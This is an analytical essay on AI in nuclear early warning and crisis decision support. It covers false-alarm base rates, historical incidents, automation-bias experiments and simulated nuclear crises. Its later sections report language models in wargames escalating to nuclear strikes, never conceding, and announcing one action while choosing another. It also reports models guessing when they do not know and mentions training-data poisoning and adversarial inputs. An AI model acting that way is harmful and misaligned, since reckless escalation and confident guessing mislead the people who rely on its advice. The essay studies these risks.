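Many things besides missiles produce a bright infrared signal. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch and so picked up other events too. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about such readings and about changes to the sensors, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. No alarm had ever reached the last level, a missile attack conference that includes the president. Hayes found no comparable public figures for today.

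A second kind of sensor helps to rule out false alarms because few things other than a missile look like one on both infrared and radar. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble rocket exhaust in infrared, but it does not produce a missile's radar track. Falling space debris may look like a warhead on radar, but it has no burning engine for an infrared sensor to detect. American officers call the use of two physical effects "dual phenomenology".

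The value of that agreement depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and its chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000 per day. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the alarms would divide as follows:

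| Source of the alarm | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors in agreement | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| Two sensors in agreement through shared fusion software | 98 | 1,000 | About 9% |

A single alarm from an early-warning sensor is almost certainly false, even if the sensor gives a false alarm on only one in 10,000 days without an attack. Attacks are so rare that even a sensor this accurate produces more false alarms than true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Requiring two independent sensors to agree overcomes this problem because both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, on average.

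The last row shows the result if shared software raises the rate of joint errors to one in 100,000 days. That would happen if the second sensor appeared to confirm just one in ten of the first sensor's mistakes. The software might, for example, interpret weak radar echoes as missiles because a satellite had already reported a launch, or one bug might corrupt both streams of data. An officer who assumed the sensors were independent would then be 99 per cent sure of an attack when the correct figure was 9 per cent.

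The starting probability matters just as much. If a severe crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor would have about a 91 per cent chance of signalling a real attack. The true figure is probably lower, because false alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when forces are moving and missiles are flying elsewhere. Still, the higher starting probability explains why a warning that officers dismiss in a quiet year could be very hard to dismiss in a tense one.

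### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that someone had inadvertently fed test data into the live warning computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the common account, that a technician loaded the wrong training tape, as a distortion. It says that the simulation was part of a computer test and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

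Officers found the error by reviewing the raw satellite data and checking with the radar sites, neither of which showed an attack, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) puts the satellite check six minutes after the alarm.

A machine-learning classifier trained to tell an attack from other signals might have made things worse. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the simulated data on the display had all the signs of a strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the classifier on similar simulations, and it would probably have labelled the data an attack with high confidence. The system needed a barrier between test data and live data, and the air force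 built a separate test facility for $16 million.

Accounts of the incident usually include a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In the story, a call woke him at 3 a.m. with a report of 2,200 Soviet missiles, and he was a minute from calling the president when he learned it was a false alarm. If the hour is right, the story cannot be about that morning's alarm. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better, but the conflicting dates are a reason to treat the details with caution.

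### June 1980: a faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching, and the Pentagon's screens began to show an attack too.

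Hart and Goldwater traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly transmitting an attack report with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because they had no display of what they were sending out. The false warning recurred three days later, when staff ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause.

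Three signs revealed the error within minutes: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Command posts could see the first sign only because the satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to them, bypassing NORAD's computers. A modern fusion system that gave officers a single merged picture could remove that check unless they could also see the raw feeds.

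A classifier at the sensors would not have helped, because the sensors were working. Software trained on normal message traffic might have detected the strange numbers, but a much simpler tool could have done so too. NORAD's engineers added an error-detecting code, which checks whether a message has changed in transmission, and a display of outgoing messages.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. But they also asked whether the same staff could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it. GAO, however, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions are defensible, since no one was about to order a launch, but a fault in a 46-cent part had led bomber crews to start their engines.

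### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites, in operation for about a year, reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up that night in a way that maximised reflections from high clouds. RFE/RL reported that a computer program meant to filter out such reflections failed.

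Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false. He reasoned mainly that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. Those radars would have picked up real missiles minutes after the satellites did. The alarm came three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, when an American attack seemed more plausible than usual.

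Of the four incidents, a classifier had the best chance of helping in this one, because the error was in interpreting a real signal. With enough recordings of sunlit clouds, a network might have learned to reject them. But the satellites had been working for only a year, and Forden suggests that this alignment may have been the first since they entered service, so the training data might not have included such a case. The Soviet Union eventually launched satellites into a different orbit to view the same missile fields from a second angle, which did not require predicting every kind of reflection.

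Petrov reasoned about strategy, which a classifier of infrared signals would not do, but the same reasoning could have misled him. If the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, their number would have made the alarm more credible. A real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at command centres might have looked like a malfunction.

### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews detected it and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Its path resembled that of a missile sent to explode a warhead high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger strike. The scientists had given notice of the launch, but according to the Nuclear Museum, the message never reached the crews, probably because of a bureaucratic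 error. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that connects the Russian president with military commanders.

The rocket's path led away from Russia, and the warning satellites would have shown no launches from the American missile fields. Accounts still differ on how dangerous the episode was. Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised for a full-scale attack, but also that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack on the way. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) contrasts a former CIA official's view that this was the most dangerous moment of the missile age with evidence that Moscow quickly recognised the mistake. Quick recognition fits better with what the Russian sensors could show at the time.

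Better tracking software might have ruled out a threat sooner. But a classifier designed only to detect rockets would have correctly identified the object as a rocket without ruling out a threat. The crews had not received the launch notice, which was an administrative problem.

### What machine learning could improve

In two of these four cases, the computers generated the false attack while the sensors were working properly. Machine learning would be more useful against the far more numerous alarms that begin with an ambiguous sensor reading. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon detected a spent rocket stage that was about to fall out of orbit and registered it as a missile launch. Software trained on many such objects, with access to a catalogue of orbits, would have had a good chance of identifying the rocket stage correctly.

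Software could also help by tracking missiles faster. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD called a threat assessment conference, though the missile was harmless. Software that narrowed the possible paths faster could show that such a missile was harmless before the warning reached senior officers.

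Software could also provide earlier warning, but it would save little time. Blair allows three minutes between the satellite's first detection and the duty teams' report. If software shortened that to one minute, leaders would gain two minutes. Software cannot speed up radar confirmation in the same way, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. Some newer missiles fly low enough to delay radar detection further.

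The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* nevertheless lists extra decision time as one stabilising effect of using AI in early warning. That seems right, since even two more minutes would nearly double the time Lewis estimates the president would have. But the memo also lists several ways the software could mislead, and the shortage of suitable data makes most of them worse.

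### Why the software is hard to trust

Engineers have plenty of data on missile launches. Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift at the American satellite control base, and combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. A neural network can learn from these launches what a rocket looks like. But there are no examples of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state, so engineers must invent the data to train a system to recognize one. The evidence that a system works is therefore better the more closely its task resembles detecting a launch.

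Testing presents the same difficulty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a sensor gives a false alarm less than once in 10,000 days, its operators would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without one. To show directly that two sensors give false alarms at the same time only once in 100 million days would take around 800,000 years. Engineers can run millions of simulated cases in an afternoon, but those cover only the conditions someone thought to simulate. The argument that two sensors are independent therefore has to rest mainly on how engineers built them, and any shared software weakens it.

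A real attack would also create conditions that no peacetime test contains. Many missiles might be in flight at once, explosions could interfere with the sensors, and some radars might already be out of action. A neural network trained on peacetime data could miss missiles or report ones that don't exist. If it has learned to reject unusual readings, it may reject the first signs of an attack.

Nor would an opponent be passive. It could change the brightness of a rocket's exhaust, or design decoys around the features on which a classifier relies. The Federation of American Scientists warns of adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a network misreads them, and of poisoned training data, in which an attacker has planted misleading cases. A deceiver might want to hide an attack or, less plausibly, to create the appearance of one. (Breaking into the network or blinding the satellites would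 be a more direct way to do either.)

Finally, the software may overstate the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days, as they often do to stop a network from ignoring the rare category. With the sensor in the earlier example, the classifier would give any alarm a 99.99 per cent chance of being real. That would be correct if attacks occurred every other day. If they occurred on one day in a million, the same alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Engineers can correct for this, but they need an estimate of how likely an attack is, which has to come from political judgement. Agahi makes the related point that software may detect a launch well and still lack the context to tell whether it is a threat.

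Generative systems can also produce fluent but false explanations. The Federation of American Scientists recommends tests under realistic conditions with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. This is sensible because an officer's reaction to a figure of 99.99 per cent matters as much as the figure, and automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) may be strongest when time is short.

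### Better warning and the temptation to rely on it

History gives good reason to think that better warning calms crises. Forden found that in three of the four incidents, officials decided not to respond because satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) concluded that American warning satellites had been most useful for assuring leaders that nobody had launched missiles. A government without such satellites would take longer to dispel its suspicions of an attack. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that Russia's system could detect a massive attack but had serious limits beyond that, which was worrying for both countries.

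Good warning can also calm the other side, because a system that cancels a false alarm before the bombers start their engines gives the opponent nothing to react to. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and an official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

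The counterargument is that warning not only reassures but also makes launch on warning possible. The National Security Archive (2019) documents how this option entered American war plans under Carter and Reagan, once the infrared satellites were in service. Technology helped to make the option practical, but the wish for it was older. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 already described firing on warning as the best answer to submarine missiles aimed at American silos. Blair argued that the move toward launch on warning weakened an older safeguard, under which leaders would wait until they had confirmed that a nuclear attack was in progress or had already occurred.

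In the earlier example, greater reliance on a better sensor could cancel its benefit. Suppose machine learning cuts one sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one in 100,000 days. An alarm from it now has a 9 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. If leaders still wait for a second, independent sensor, they are safer than before. But if the improvement persuades them to act on the first sensor alone, the false alarms on which they might act rise a thousandfold, from one in 100 million days to one in 100,000. No government has announced such a change, but a shorter missile flight time would create pressure for it.

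Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes studied, American commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of attacks on forces abroad, where missiles may arrive within minutes. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release such a report, but in a crisis a local commander may reduce this to one. Troops who put on protective gear because of a false report lose little, so the trade is reasonable there, but it would be much less reasonable for nuclear retaliation. Hayes notes that the two kinds of warning share satellites and ground stations, so faults in that equipment could affect both.

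Wright would take launch on warning out of American war plans to remove the temptation to use it. When he wrote, the United States had about 1,500 warheads on land-based and submarine missiles, and he pointed out that losing all 450 missiles in silos would still leave 1,050 warheads at sea. He thought it absurd that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. Officials replied that a president should keep every option, and that putting missiles back on alert in a crisis could start a race to do so. Wright answered the second objection by saying that without a plan to launch on warning, nobody would need to put missiles back on alert.

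His argument is much weaker for a state that cannot count on well-hidden submarines. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) found that even cutting each side to about 500 warheads on high alert would not reduce the risk of a launch after a false alarm, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. A more accurate sensor would make an alarm more credible, but it would not make those forces less vulnerable.

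## AI advice to the people who decide

Officers and analysts turn a warning into a briefing before it reaches a president. Decision-support software helps them do this, and it can shape the decision even if a human gives every order. It can select and summarise reports, estimate what the opponent intends, rank the options and suggest how soon someone has to choose.

### One briefing, from raw reports to options

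Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in the third week of a conventional war. Overnight, one side's intelligence centre receives 400 reports, and several of them mention that the opponent's mobile missile launchers have left their bases. Software drafts a two-page briefing for the president. It could make a different error at each step:

| What the software does | Possible error | Who could catch it |
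|---|---|---|
| Selects 20 of the 400 reports | Omits one showing the opponent's bombers parked without crews | An analyst who searches the rejected reports |
| Summarises them | Turns "may disperse if attacked" into "dispersing to attack" | An analyst who reads the original |
| Estimates intent | Puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 28 per cent instead of 4 per cent | A regional specialist who asks what else could explain the movement |
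| Ranks the options | Puts a strike first because it scores options by launchers destroyed | A planner who knows how the scoring works |
| Sets the pace | Shows a 40-minute deadline, after which the launchers will be hard to find | An adviser who asks what happens if the president waits |

Software could misjudge a state's intent by relying on peacetime data. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack was 2 per cent before the state dispersed its launchers, and that a state about to attack would disperse them 95 per cent of the time. If states with no such plan disperse theirs only 5 per cent of the time, as they might in peacetime, the movement raises the chance of an attack to 28 per cent. But in the third week of a war, half of such states might disperse their launchers just to protect them, and the right answer would then be about 4 per cent. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so checking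 the software's calculations would not reveal the mistake.

The president is the last person who could catch any of these errors and the least equipped to do so. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, draws on interviews with 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. One pointed out that a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and that a president might take the polish as a sign that subordinates had already applied their judgement. Another worried that leaders under extreme time pressure would choose from a few prepared options they did not know well, which an adversary might be able to predict. Several feared "good decisions based on bad information".

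The study grew out of a concern among NTI's scientific advisers that keeping a "human in the loop" (a person who must approve the decision) may be necessary but insufficient. The briefing example supports this concern, since a human approves the final choice and all five errors can still go undetected. The interviews are weaker evidence of how likely this is, because Shaw and colleagues present a range of opinions, not a consensus, and often attribute a point to a single interviewee.

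### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

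Air defence has produced fatal examples of both. During the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed. The operators had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after a computer classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

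The Patriot operators had little to go on besides the machine, though they are often blamed for trusting it too much. The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could look at raw satellite data and call the radar sites. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses army and navy air defence as one of three case studies and concludes that training, design and procedures can all reduce the bias. A second source of information would probably have helped the Patriot crews more than warnings about overtrust.

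The opposite error is to disregard a system that is right. It contributed to the disaster in 1988 when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

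Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people take advice from AI in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

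People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

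These figures measure reliance on the advice. Only part of that reliance was automation bias, because some of the advice was right and people should have taken it. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are a more direct sign that knowledge of AI helps. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that led to the right answer rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent.

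In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, the cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

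The result for excessive distrust is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups were more prone to aversion than to bias. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is about what would be expected if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it was counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

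The better result on automation bias is encouraging, but the test conditions were very different from those in a nuclear command post. The cadets were student volunteers, and the civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Nobody in either group faced a nuclear decision, and the design could not detect errors of omission. Participants also received wrong advice often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A nuclear decision aid might be right for years before its first serious mistake, so its users would have little practice in doubting it.

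Trust can also spread from one task to another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that if machines are increasingly right about tactical matters, decision-makers will give their recommendations more weight elsewhere in national security. A commander who has seen software correctly identify thousands of conventional targets may also trust its estimate of an enemy leader's intentions, even though it has almost no track record of making such estimates.

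### What current models do when they do not know

An adviser who admits ignorance is much safer than one who guesses, and current language models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and measures how often they guess when they do not know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

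Astra's guessing rate of 59 per cent is the share of wrong answers among the questions it does not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100. With a guessing rate of 59 per cent, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer 16. More than a quarter of its 84 answers would then be wrong. With a rate of 4 per cent, it would give only one or two wrong answers.

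Some models do come close to that. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives a rate of 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon; the firm put Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent. The rate can also change sharply between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it had dropped from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but the next version of Astra was worse. A military that approved one version of a model would have to test the next one afresh.

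The test covers general knowledge, and a model may guess less when it summarises documents it is given. But a wrong prediction of what an enemy leader will do tomorrow is harder to catch than a wrong answer about geography, which is easy to check in a reference book.

One remedy, which Shaw and colleagues propose for early warning, is to have several distinct models vote. If three models each err 10 per cent of the time, a majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. As with warning sensors, this holds only if their errors are independent, and commercial language models train on much of the same text.

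### Arguments over AI advice

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) focuses on false confidence. He warns that small errors could spread through connected systems, and that leaders under stress could trust the result without knowing that AI had shaped it. He judged language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, when he wrote this, but the guessing rates suggest that his worry about reliability still applies. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments behind nuclear options. He accepts AI for warhead design and for weapon safety and security, where he sees clear value and little risk.

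Disclosure would take little effort, and it would let an adviser ask the right questions about the briefing in the example, though the adviser would still have to find the answers elsewhere. If nearly every report carried the same label, readers would soon stop noticing it.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that the Pentagon should use language models to estimate how an adversary would respond to American actions. In his example, the United States has destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii.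 Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several, and humans would still decide. Peters argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

It is hard to find out whether it does. Peters's invented figures add up to a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 70 comparable cases to tell a true rate of 12 per cent from one of 24 per cent, and no state has ever attacked a Chinese naval base in a war between nuclear powers. This lack of cases is a reason to distrust the precision of the numbers, which could make a guess look like a measurement. It is not a reason to prefer the guesses of human experts, who have no better record to learn from. A model might still help by listing reactions that the staff had overlooked.

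In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford (2026), a former senior State Department official for arms control, argues that AI advice should be compared with what a president has now, which is a limited menu of prepared strikes and a few minutes to choose. AI might let the president ask to spare certain targets and quickly see the military effect and likely civilian deaths. But Ford doubts that deterrence and escalation management can be automated at all, because they depend on the fears, values and politics of the people involved.

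His distinction is useful because one kind of advice is easier to check than the other. Engineers can test an estimate of blast damage against physics and past weapons tests, but they have no equivalent test for an estimate of a leader's resolve. Even so, a plan that software drew up three minutes ago would lack the review that officers and lawyers give a prepared one, and considering more options could use up the time the software was meant to save.

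AI might also suggest ways out of a crisis. Shaw and colleagues argue that nuclear use could result from a failure of imagination, and that software able to explore many diplomatic options quickly could find a settlement nobody had considered. This is probably the safest kind of advice, since officials can reject a poor proposal before sending it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated crises, also describes crisis communication, target selection and the assessment of escalation as likelier roles for AI than launch authority.

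### More time or less

Whether AI gives leaders more time to think depends largely on what sets their deadline. The time left for deliberation is roughly

time to deliberate = time until the opponent's next major move − time for analysis − time to carry out the decision

Suppose that in a conventional war the opponent's next major strike is 120 minutes away, analysis takes 60 minutes and carrying out a decision takes 20. The leader then has 40 minutes to deliberate. If AI cuts the analysis to 10 minutes, the leader has 90. But if the opponent also uses AI and can strike again in 40 minutes, the leader has only 10, less than before either side used AI.

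Once a missile is in the air, its flight time sets a deadline that the other side's software cannot shorten. Faster analysis would then give the leader more time to decide, although only a few minutes. Before any launch, the pace depends on what both sides choose to do, and AI is more likely to speed it up. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios. A faster pace could reduce their deliberation time most in those scenarios.

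In conventional targeting, the time AI saves seems to have gone mostly into more strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war with Iran, the Pentagon's Maven targeting system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces hit thousands of targets in a short period. Ford cites a press report that an operator could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The operator may have needed less time because the software had already done some of the checking, but nobody seems to have used the time saved to think longer about each target.

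How safe a government thinks its nuclear weapons are would affect what it chooses to do in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare as a possible danger. Horowitz expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI, but thinks second-strike capabilities matter more. He argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A president with submarines safely at sea could use an extra ten minutes to check the briefing, while one who expected to lose most of the country's missiles might launch sooner instead.

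## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders have never taken advice from a language model during a war between nuclear powers, so researchers test models in invented crises. In a typical experiment, the model receives a scenario, a role such as president or adviser, and a list of actions ranging from concessions to nuclear attack. The researchers repeat the exercise and count how often the model picks each kind of action. Some experiments consist of a single question, while others are wargames with dozens of turns, in which each choice changes the situation the model faces next.

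The results depend heavily on the set-up. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the same model in a different crisis, and it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs.

### The experiments of 2024

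In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, in charge of invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

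*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts, which later studies did not do. In the study, 107 national security experts played a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and models simulated the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended on whether they wrote out a discussion between the players or only listed the team's actions. The simulated players barely interacted, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background. These results are too mixed to prove that models are more aggressive than people, though later writers sometimes cite the study as proof of this.

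### The rules of Payne's tournament

The most detailed study so far is *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and State Beta had 347, but Beta had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

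In every turn, a model first assessed the situation and then predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be something else. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's announcement or action before choosing. The models picked from 30 written options, to which Payne had attached values that they could not see:

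| Value | Number of options | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender |
| 0 | 1 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions, conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear signals, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy cities |
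| 1,000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher value gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two values, and a lead of five points won the game. In scenarios with a deadline, the side with more territory at the deadline won. A threat to destroy cities counted as only 350 until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

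Payne also added accidents, in which any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming an action one to three steps higher. The player who took the action learned that the escalation was an accident, but the opponent saw only the result.

### How often the models went nuclear

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. By Payne's count, 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out war, and 16 (76 per cent) involved threats to destroy cities. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond a nuclear signal.

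| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached "tactical use" (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats to cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action they took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives a rate of 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix.

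The 95 per cent figure for tactical use is probably somewhat too high. It includes every action at 450 or above, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats, and Payne mentions three times when such a threat came before any nuclear use. It also includes actions that reached 450 by accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. In those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 and 950, and the game raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

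*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only make a crisis worse and that Payne included them in each model's totals. It adds that even the most aggressive model reached tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11 per cent of its actions. This is compatible with nuclear use in nearly every game, because one such action is enough for a game to count. If each side had a 5 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon in each turn, 87 per cent of 20-turn games would include at least one use.

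### What a deadline changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. The median value of its highest action in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 450 in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one.

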